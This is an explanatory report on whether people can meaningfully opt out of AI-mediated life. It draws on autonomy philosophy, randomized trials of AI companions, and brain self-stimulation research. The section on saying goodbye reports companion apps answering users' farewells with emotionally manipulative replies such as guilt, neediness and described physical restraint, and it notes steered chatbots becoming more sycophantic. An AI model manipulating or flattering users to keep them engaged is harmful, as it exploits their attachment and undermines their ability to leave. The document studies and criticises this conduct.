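# Opting Out of AI-Mediated Life: Whether Human Choice and Control Can Survive Highly Capable AI

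## What it takes to be able to opt out

Opting out of AI-mediated life means declining or leaving a service, a relationship or a whole way of living that runs through artificial intelligence. People can do this alone or as part of a group. Most of the concepts in the present debate come from philosophers who argued about the conditions of free choice long before AI existed. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, for purposes ranging from programming to friendship. The strongest systems act as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

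One worry about highly capable AI is that hardly anyone could end up managing to refuse it, even if governments kept every right to refuse in place and no company forced anyone to use it.

### A right to refuse everything

Ana, a hypothetical woman, lives in a city where AI handles somewhat more of daily life than it does now. The law lets her refuse any AI system. Her bank must let her speak to a human on request, but it has closed its branches, and its staffed phone line opens only two mornings a week. Her clinic lets her skip the automated intake, but she then waits eleven weeks to see a doctor. The agency that rents out most of the flats in her district scores applicants with a model. She may withhold her data, but her application then goes to the bottom of the pile. Her friends' AI assistants arrange their dinners, and people forget to ring her. Ana could put up with any one of these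 problems for a while, but she can't put up with all of them and keep a home, a doctor and her friends, so she accepts the AI systems like everyone else.

Ana's situation combines three things a person might want to refuse. The first is using AI. She can delete the assistant and write her own letters, and the main drawback is the extra time this takes.

Opting out of AI decisions is harder than giving up one's own AI tools, because somebody else runs the system. A renter who deletes her AI assistant is still scored by the letting agency. To avoid being scored, she needs the agency's cooperation or a law that compels it.

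The third kind of opting out is from a society shaped by AI. Suppose Ana has managed the other two, so she uses no AI and a person decides all her applications. AI still affects the wages in her trade, the subjects her grandson studies and the news her neighbours act on, and she has nothing to withdraw from. She also can't bring back the bank counter on her own, because a bank keeps a counter open only if enough customers use it. Forty thousand customers like her might keep it open. She could move away, but only to a place where other people already maintain a different way of life. Opting out of a society shaped by AI therefore takes a group, or a state acting for one.

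Ana has nominal autonomy, meaning that she is free on paper but lacks the conditions for meaningful choice. A choice is meaningful when the options are acceptable and the person understands them, can take them without losing too much, and judges them by her own values. Ana's exit cost is whatever she loses by leaving or refusing, including money, services, relationships or standing.

Being hard to leave doesn't by itself mean an arrangement is bad. A good job is hard to leave because it is good. Ana's arrangement is hard to leave because what she would go back to has mostly gone. Even small obstacles can keep people where they are. In the Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the industrial engineer Barrett Caldwell predicted that people would be offered control over important decision-making technologies by 2035, but that most wouldn't use it unless doing so was easy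 and cheap. He compared it to privacy settings, where most people take the default. If his forecast is right, people could end up in Ana's position without any single refusal having been very hard.

### Enough options, and the right ones

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher at Oxford, gives the fullest account of what a person needs to choose autonomously in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation.

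Raz used two imaginary people to explain the options condition, as Polanowska-Sygulska (2025) describes in *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*. One is a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life. He has what he needs to survive and can make choices, such as whether to scratch the left or right side of his nose, but all of them are trivial and short-term. The other is a woman on a desert island where a ferocious beast hunts her. Her choices are far from trivial, but staying alive takes all her strength and wit, so she never gets to decide anything else.

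Counting a person's options therefore tells us little about whether she can opt out. A settings page with forty switches can leave her in the position of Joseph Raz's man in the pit, who has only trivial choices, if none of the switches affects anything she cares about. Someone who spends her evenings appealing against one automated refusal after another is closer to Raz's woman on the island, who must devote all her choices to escaping the animal that hunts her.

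The political philosopher Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, draws a further lesson from the pit. The man lost meaningful choice through bad luck alone, so a person can lose it without being wronged. This matters for Ana, who would have trouble naming a culprit. The bank closed its branches because customers had stopped coming, and they had stopped coming because the app was good.

Wall also argues that adding options can make things worse. He calls some options enticing, meaning that people tend to take them once they are available, even if they had decided beforehand that they would rather not. His extreme example is the song of the Sirens. Removing such an option might leave a person more in charge of her life.

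Other options are what Wall calls vital, meaning that a person needs them to go on living the life she has chosen. His example is a man who has built his life around a family farm when market pressure drives such farms out of business. The man still has plenty of options on any general list, but he has lost the one his life depended on, and after thirty years he can't simply pick up another. Wall concludes that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, because too much rapid change takes away things people have already committed to. It must also leave room for new ways of living. He suspects these two demands conflict so badly that no set of options would be adequate for everyone in a modern society.

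Philosophers disagree about whether bad options contribute to autonomy. Raz held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good, so losing a worthless option does not diminish that value. David Enoch, in his chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, finds this too strong. The disagreement would matter if an AI system removed only mistakes from people's lives. If Raz is right, such a system takes away nothing that autonomy needs, provided enough good options remain and nobody is being manipulated, but it may take away a good deal if Enoch is right.

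Polanowska-Sygulska doubts that Raz's ideal has survived. She compares it with Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, in which a few technology companies gather data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it, and concludes that refined reflection on autonomy is now futile. That conclusion seems wrong, because Raz's account explains what people lose if these companies succeed. Companies that filter what people see and steer what they do threaten the independence that he considers necessary for autonomy, so their success would leave fewer people autonomous.

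### Whether the wish is one's own

A person can have good options and still choose among them based on desires that somebody else put there. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a test for this in 1971, based on the desires people have about their own desires. A second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to move one to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving didn't rule him, while a willing addict is glad of the craving. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary on a university philosophy site, adds that the willing addict would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if he lost it. Frankfurt also describes a wanton addict, who has no view about which of his desires should win.

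The usual objection to requiring a higher-order check on desires is that it leads to a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised August 2025) explains that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. If her desire for a drug needs a check, the check seems to need one too, and so on.

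John Christman, who wrote that entry, had proposed a solution in 1991, which was to look at how the desire arose. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes his conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance also must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

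If a man talks to a chatbot every night and would hate to stop, Frankfurt would ask whether he is glad to be someone who wants this. Christman would also ask whether the man would have resisted the attachment had he seen how it grew, including any features the company tuned to bring him back each evening. Mele points out a gap in Christman's wording, since the rationality condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. A man could have thought clearly when he took up the habit but be unable to think clearly about it now. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well.

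Both tests rely on people's ability to report on themselves, which is less reliable than it feels. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the face they found most attractive and the experimenters then handed them a different one. Most didn't notice, and explained a choice they had never made. The choice was minor, so the result may not carry over to a marriage or a career, but it is still a reason not to treat "I'm happy with this" as conclusive. Cavalli thinks autonomy comes in degrees and depends heavily on a person's surroundings, which automated systems increasingly design.

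In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described a less obvious way of losing one's own judgment, which is to form adaptive preferences by adjusting to the options one happens to have. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. But people also adjust their preferences on purpose, and often wisely. Elster called this character planning and thought it harmless to autonomy, or even good for it.

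*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) shows how hard it is to tell adaptive preferences from character planning. Both have causes, so having a cause can't be the difference. Unconscious origin can't be the difference either, because most wants, such as hunger and sleepiness, arise unconsciously. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the preference's true explanation. The fox couldn't keep believing the grapes were sour if he fully understood that he believed it only because they hung too high. If Ana knows that the counters are gone and decides to make the best of the banking app, that is character planning. If she instead finds that she never much cared for talking to bank clerks, her preference is adaptive, like the fox's.

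Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, shifts attention from the chooser to whoever has power over her. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as non-domination, which is freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it or use it kindly. On this view, a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, Ana's freedom depends on who could close the phone line and whether anyone could stop them.

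### The contented person

All of these accounts can explain what is wrong with the life of someone who is trapped and miserable, but they differ about someone who is trapped but content. Imagine that Ana's brother lives in a building where an AI system runs everything. It makes good choices about his work, meals and company. He has no real alternative and has never wanted one.

On Frankfurt's view, the brother may be fully autonomous. If he wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desires he has, their content doesn't matter. Christman would need to know how he came to have those desires, and Colburn would need to know whether the lack of alternatives shaped his contentment without his awareness. Either could still approve of his life. For Pettit, the answer depends on whether anybody holds unchecked power over the building, however happy its residents are.

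Wall thinks the brother lacks something whatever his history. Wall describes a person who has no significant options but gets the life he would have chosen anyway. That person is satisfied but has no control, since he couldn't have shaped his life differently had he wanted to. In another of Wall's cases, you weigh several options, choose the best, and later learn that it was the only one you ever had. Wall expects that most people would feel the choice had lacked something. This is persuasive, but it may not convince the brother, who could learn the same thing about his building and not mind.

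Wall's view faces a serious objection. People freely enter monasteries and armies, where others will command them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if nobody in such a position counts as autonomous, then "autonomous" begins to seem like a label for the ways of life a particular theorist approves of. Wall replies by distinguishing two ideas of an autonomous life. On the first, a person need only have chosen her life autonomously, even if it contains no further choices. On the second, she must go on making her own decisions. Wall accepts the second, but allows that binding commitments, such as an equal marriage, are part of running one's own life. He doesn't say exactly where the line falls between a commitment and a surrender.

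There is a separate dispute about how bad the loss would be. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on AI as a hidden existential risk, argues that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy, and cites the old excuse that a happy slave needs no freeing. Wall makes the weaker claim that autonomy is one component of a good life among several, so the brother's health and friendships might outweigh what he has lost. Wall's claim looks easier to defend, because people often trade some control for comfort and not all of them are making a mistake.

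Still, even if Frankfurt is right about the brother today, one reason to keep the brother's options open is that he might change his mind. His contentment does him little harm as long as an alternative still exists, but if it has gone, he will find that out when he needs it.

### Three routes and four questions

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can crave a drug that he no longer much enjoys. That someone keeps returning to something is therefore weak evidence that it is good for him, or even that it is pleasant.

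Highly capable AI could lead to nominal autonomy in at least three ways. AI companions, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, could make leaving feel like losing someone. Engineered pleasure, meaning good feelings that technology produces directly, could remove the wish to leave. In a managed environment like the brother's building, where an AI system sets or steers most of the options, a person might have nothing left to decide.

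The conditions that Raz and the others set out can be turned into four questions for any such arrangement:

1. Is there an alternative? It has to be one that a person could build a life on, which rules out the choices in the pit, and for some people it has to be the particular one their lives already depend on.
2. What does taking it cost? The price includes friends and standing as well as money, and a legal right to refuse doesn't lower it.
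3. Does the person's judgment remain their own? Frankfurt, Christman and Elster give different tests, and someone can pass one and fail another.
4. Who keeps the alternative in existence? Somebody has to staff the phone line, and Pettit would add that whoever can close it at will has power over everyone who relies on it.

The last of these is partly about money. Wall distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it. The farmer has an interest in family farming, but other people are obliged to keep it alive for him only if that interest is weighty enough to justify the burden on them. Sometimes it won't be. Wall argues that a society that then lets the farms go should admit it has put the community's economic interests above the autonomy of some of its members.

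## AI companions: the trials, and how easily users can leave

Most people who turn to AI for company use an ordinary chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before starting a trial with them. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. They had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT far more often than apps built for companionship (68% against 5%). In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults, 31% of regular users of language models used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter for meaningful conversation. American figures are lower. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026),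 in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

Nobody has to use an AI companion, and deleting one takes seconds. Leaving can still be very hard for a user who has grown attached to it and let other friendships lapse. It is hard to learn how often this happens by studying existing users, because lonely people may be more likely to start using companions. Trials that randomly assign people to use a companion avoid this problem.

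### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues, mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, gave people versions of one chatbot that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how strongly they acted to build a personal bond. A strongly relationship-seeking version joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and disclosed more about itself as the conversation went on. The opposite version was cold and formal.

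The researchers set the strength with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The researchers computed a fixed list of the same length, the steering vector *v*, and replaced the list at layer 31, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*. They did this in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 the researchers add one copy of the vector, and at −1 they subtract one.

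To find *v*, they put together about 16,000 examples, each with a warm reply and a distant reply to the same message. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

The trial steered the model instead of simply telling it to be friendly, because users can override an instruction. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The same requests moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point, though the steering was slightly stronger than in the trial. In a check with 297 people, participants saw more relationship-seeking as the steering strength (λ) increased, and the replies stayed coherent.

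Turning up the dial also made the model more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to flattery, which makes the effect of warmth alone harder to isolate. This matters less for understanding real products, where warmth and flattery probably occur together.

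### What a month of warmth did

The main trial randomly assigned each participant one of five doses between −1 and +1, a topic (their own lives or British policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

Kirk and colleagues also recruited another 1,506 people, who had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. This single-exposure group helps to show whether one conversation can change anything. The researchers randomised doses within each trial but didn't randomise people between the two trials, so comparisons across them are weaker.

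After the first conversation, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth conversation the lead was down to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm versions about as fast as they rose for the cold ones. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

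Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a measure the researchers call separation distress. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in all groups, and faster with more warmth, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Over the same month, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined, also faster with more warmth.

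Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting and liking diverging. That goes slightly beyond the data, because sadness that something is over is only a loose measure of wanting it again. Many people are sad on the last day of a holiday without craving holidays. The difference in how fast the sadness rose was also barely statistically significant.

People's answers about whether they would seek AI companionship in future are better evidence. After a month with a warm version, people rated themselves about 6 points more likely to do so than people who had a cold version. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on this rating a month later, so repeated use seems to matter.

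The study also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the very end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in the single-exposure group. But the warm versions did not get more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because participants with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and fell at full strength, where the displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 behaved like their own chatbot at about λ = 0.28, and scores had been rising by roughly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model was therefore more than halfway to the level that produced the most attachment, whether or not developers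 intended this. One likely reason is that developers train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing.

Over the month, people who used the warm versions showed no difference from those who used the cold ones in depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing or social connection. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but the improvement shrank as the weeks went on. People who talked about their own lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who argued about policy, but the difference was 0.06 of a standard deviation, too small for anyone to notice in themselves.

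The researchers also looked at how each person changed over the month, because averages could hide a minority who fared badly. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. If the warm version also comes with emotional conversations, the estimate is one extra person for every 11. Their figures imply that about a fifth of people with the cold versions also showed the pattern. Some of it may be ordinary noise in people's ratings, or the effect of having a daily appointment of any kind.

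### Who stays and who stops

The trial ended on schedule, so nobody in it had to decide to leave. A smaller experiment followed people afterwards. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the experiment ended, they asked participants whether they had continued. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 (62%) had kept playing word games and 14 (22%) had kept using Replika. Six of those 14 were still using it when they answered.

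This result would be very surprising if companions were reliably hard to stop using. The experiment also found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. People who wanted company more at the start were more likely to attribute a mind to the chatbot, and those who did reported larger effects, mostly positive, on their relationships with friends and family.

Still, the result may not hold for people who seek companions out. These participants were assigned a companion at random, and most of them presumably had no particular need for one, so the trial could have found little dependence even if some people who choose companions struggle to leave them. The comparison also set a high bar for habitual use, since millions of people play Wordle every day out of habit, though hardly anyone would say they couldn't stop.

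Other trials also fit this picture of weak effects on most people and stronger ones on a few. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial with 149 people in which attachment to a chatbot grew but dependency didn't. They also review a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Longer use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but the associations were small and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the paper on that trial, reports that average use was just over five minutes a day, though a few participants spent far longer. Trials like these can tell us about light users, but they include too few heavy users to show much about someone who spends every evening with a companion.

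*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had chosen a companion for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then about a quarter (108) had stopped, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they had left Character.AI or chatbots altogether. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. Using them for companionship or confiding in them made no clear difference to whether people stayed.

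A quarter leaving within a year suggests that many people can leave, but the figure is uncertain. Nearly 60% of the original sample had left the recruitment platform by the time of the second survey, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Heavier users and happier users were both less likely to complete the follow-up. Since heavy users tend to continue, their absence probably makes quitting look more common than it was. Self-selection at the start has the opposite effect. The study admitted only people who had used the companion platform for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year, so it missed people who tried it for a few days and lost interest. We also don't know whether the 108 who quit found it hard to stop.

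Zhang and colleagues also found that people who kept up heavier use had lower wellbeing, and that this was associated with spending less time with other people in person. They corrected statistically for the missing participants, but this can't remove all the bias from their absence. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with other people simultaneously, so it can't show which came first. For example, a man may well talk to a chatbot more because his friends have moved away.

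If companions do displace some human company, leaving them becomes harder over time without anyone planning it. The friends a user would go back to have made other arrangements, much as a bank closes a counter that too few customers use. Those friends lose something too, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because they might have wanted company on an evening the user spent with a chatbot.

Switching from one AI companion to another may be easier than giving them up. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users' view of it was moving towards their view of their own companion. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to leave a particular company, but less so for those who want to spend less time with chatbots, because a replacement is always available.

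### Saying goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of real chats, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A company can program its app to detect a farewell and respond to it.

To find out how companion apps respond when a user leaves, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o wrote all of the user's messages, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells".

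On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used what the researchers class as emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness aid and operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. A company can evidently build a companion that lets users leave without manipulating them.

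De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The bot answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

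| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
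| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

(For the ratings in the last column, the plain goodbye was a flatter "Okay. That's all for now.")

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the plain one did, but not because people were enjoying themselves. The hint worked by making them curious, and the others worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Some participants were being polite, and one offered to come back that evening. About three quarters of those who kept typing said again that they were leaving.

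Even the most effective reply, the hint, kept people less than a minute and a half longer than a plain goodbye did. The experiments didn't test whether such replies keep anyone using an app for months, and the cruder ones may drive people away, judging by how many said they would quit. The hint is more troubling because it delayed people without making them want to leave the app, so a company that cared only about time spent would have good reason to choose it.

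The participants had also known the bot for only 15 minutes. Guilt had no measurable effect on whether they stayed, but it might with a companion they had used for two years. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a companion that displays distress is harder to leave because users both lose a source of comfort and feel they are abandoning someone who needs them. He predicts that the tactics will work better on more attached users, which is plausible but unconfirmed. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, but neither is long enough for a bond to form.

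Users can also become attached to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed as companions. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots from four companies by having an AI model play users who became steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. Chatbots from the same company responded similarly, while differences between companies were larger. This suggests that how far a chatbot goes along with a user's growing attachment depends a good deal on how its maker trains it. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because scores from the two AI judges led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons.

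### When the company leaves first

A companion can also disappear while its user still wants it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), companions that had flirted the day before now answered any advance with "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

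In a survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit forums, De Freitas and colleagues found that respondents felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who answer surveys on a Replika forum are likely to be among the app's keenest users, so we can infer little about typical users from this result. It does show how much some people stand to lose when a company changes its product.

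Something similar happened when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found warm and critics found sycophantic. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, documents users' grief at the change and their attempts to rebuild the old personality on the new model. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored access because some subscribers needed more time to switch.

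Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. More than 21,000 signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model That Some Users Literally Fell in Love With* (Small, 2026), and one woman told the BBC that she had cried over the death of her AI husband, Barry. OpenAI also faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

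OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o, and it is hard to argue that a firm must run a product forever because some customers love it, particularly if the product may be dangerous. Pettit's concern about unchecked power still applies, because Barry's wife had no say in whether he went on existing, and would have had none even if OpenAI had decided to keep him. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that the model stayed available to software developers through the company's programming interface. Someone who could write a little code could try to rebuild a companion there for as long as OpenAI kept offering the model.

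Companies could do much to soften these losses without promising to keep every model available. They could give long notice, let users take their chat histories elsewhere, or offer a way back to the old version, as Replika eventually did. These measures would also help people who choose to leave, because users who can take their histories with them have less to lose.

### What companion laws protect

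Lawmakers have paid more attention to suicide and deception than to how easily users can leave AI companions. One case that drew attention, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, his mother alleges that he had come to see a Character.AI chatbot as a romantic partner and had withdrawn from his life offline.

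New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during a long conversation. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, as well as disclosure when a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break.

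Neither law, as enacted, bans the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and neither requires a company to give notice before it withdraws a companion. The break reminder comes closest to helping people leave, but a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see it.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave and not obstruct users who wanted to go. If a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service would have to stop promptly. Providers would also have to give advance notice when taking features offline. Such a rule would address manipulative goodbyes, which can keep a user for another minute and a half, but it can't do much about a user having nobody else to talk to.

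### Company for people who have none

For such a user, a companion may be an improvement. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. It seems to have helped because people felt heard. Over a week, each day's use brought relief again, but the relief didn't build up, so a companion may ease loneliness without curing it. In another study he describes, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. The figure is self-reported, but even if only a few of those users are right, it is a strong reason not to ban companions outright.

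De Freitas also reports an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. But outside a study, a lonely person usually isn't assigned someone to text, so her alternative to the chatbot may be watching television.

Heavy reliance is not always harmful either. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users, excluding pure roleplay. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the companion's judgment, in 63% of the conversations, but evidence of harm in only about 10%. The donors were volunteers, and harm may not show up in a chat log. Even so, a woman who relies heavily on her companion, knows how it works, knows that the company may change it, and is glad to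 have it anyway would pass Frankfurt's test and possibly Christman's, even if her friends think she is making a mistake.

People who don't want an AI companion deserve the same respect, and they shouldn't have to prove that one would be bad for them. Suppose a volunteer has been visiting an 82-year-old widower for an hour every Thursday, and the town council gives him an AI companion. He finds it pleasant enough but says he would rather have the volunteer. The council can respect his choice only if it still has a volunteer to send, and it may have stopped recruiting them once most of his neighbours said they were happy with the AI.

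## Engineered pleasure: brain stimulation and the experience machine

Drugs are a familiar form of engineered pleasure, but the pleasure usually lasts only a few hours and has drawbacks. Electrodes act on the brain more directly. Researchers have been implanting them since the 1950s, first in rats and then in people, but it is still unclear how much pleasure most of them produce.

### Rats, patients and a button

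In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) found that rats would repeatedly press a lever when the only reward was a brief electric current in their brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the experimenters left the current on for three hours, switched it off for half an hour, and compared how much the rats pressed. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed far more while the current was on. With electrodes elsewhere, some rats avoided the lever and others ignored it.

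*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats with electrodes in the best sites pressed a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate their own brains. Without stimulation, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and hardly at all after that. One rat with an electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they endured more pain for stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food.

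Olds wondered whether being in a small box made the rats press the pedal compulsively, so he made them run a maze to reach it. The average time for their first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to about 12 by the fourth, even though they had not yet received any current that day. They had learned where the pedal was and ran to it. The popular image of a rat that never stops pressing is true only for some electrode sites. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain pressed about as many times in a whole day of free access as they did when given only an hour, so they seem to have had enough.

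Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave psychiatric patients buttons that stimulated their own brains. The best known, a depressed 24-year-old man he called B-19, pressed his eagerly. One of Heath's aims was to change B-19's sexual orientation, which doctors now recognise as unethical. In a 1963 experiment by Heath's group, a 35-year-old man used a lever and a button to activate electrodes in eight parts of his brain, but the researchers kept changing which electrode each control activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

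*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most instructive case. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and it unexpectedly produced erotic sensations too. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on her finger from turning the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current, even though stimulation sometimes made her heart race. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

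### Wanting without much liking

In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) argue that most of this pressing probably wasn't for pleasure. They distinguish liking from wanting, and the brain produces the two by different mechanisms.

Rats can't describe what they like, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as newborn babies do, so researchers can measure liking by counting these reactions. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at sites where they would work to receive electrical current. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal. If the current had made food taste better, they should have licked their lips more, but they didn't, and some gaped at pure sugar.

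Dopamine, a chemical messenger that many people associate with pleasure, shows a similar split. Rats that have lost about 99% of the dopamine in the relevant pathways still react normally to sweetness. Raising dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar without making them like it more. In people, the drug L-DOPA increases dopamine but doesn't raise ratings of pleasure.

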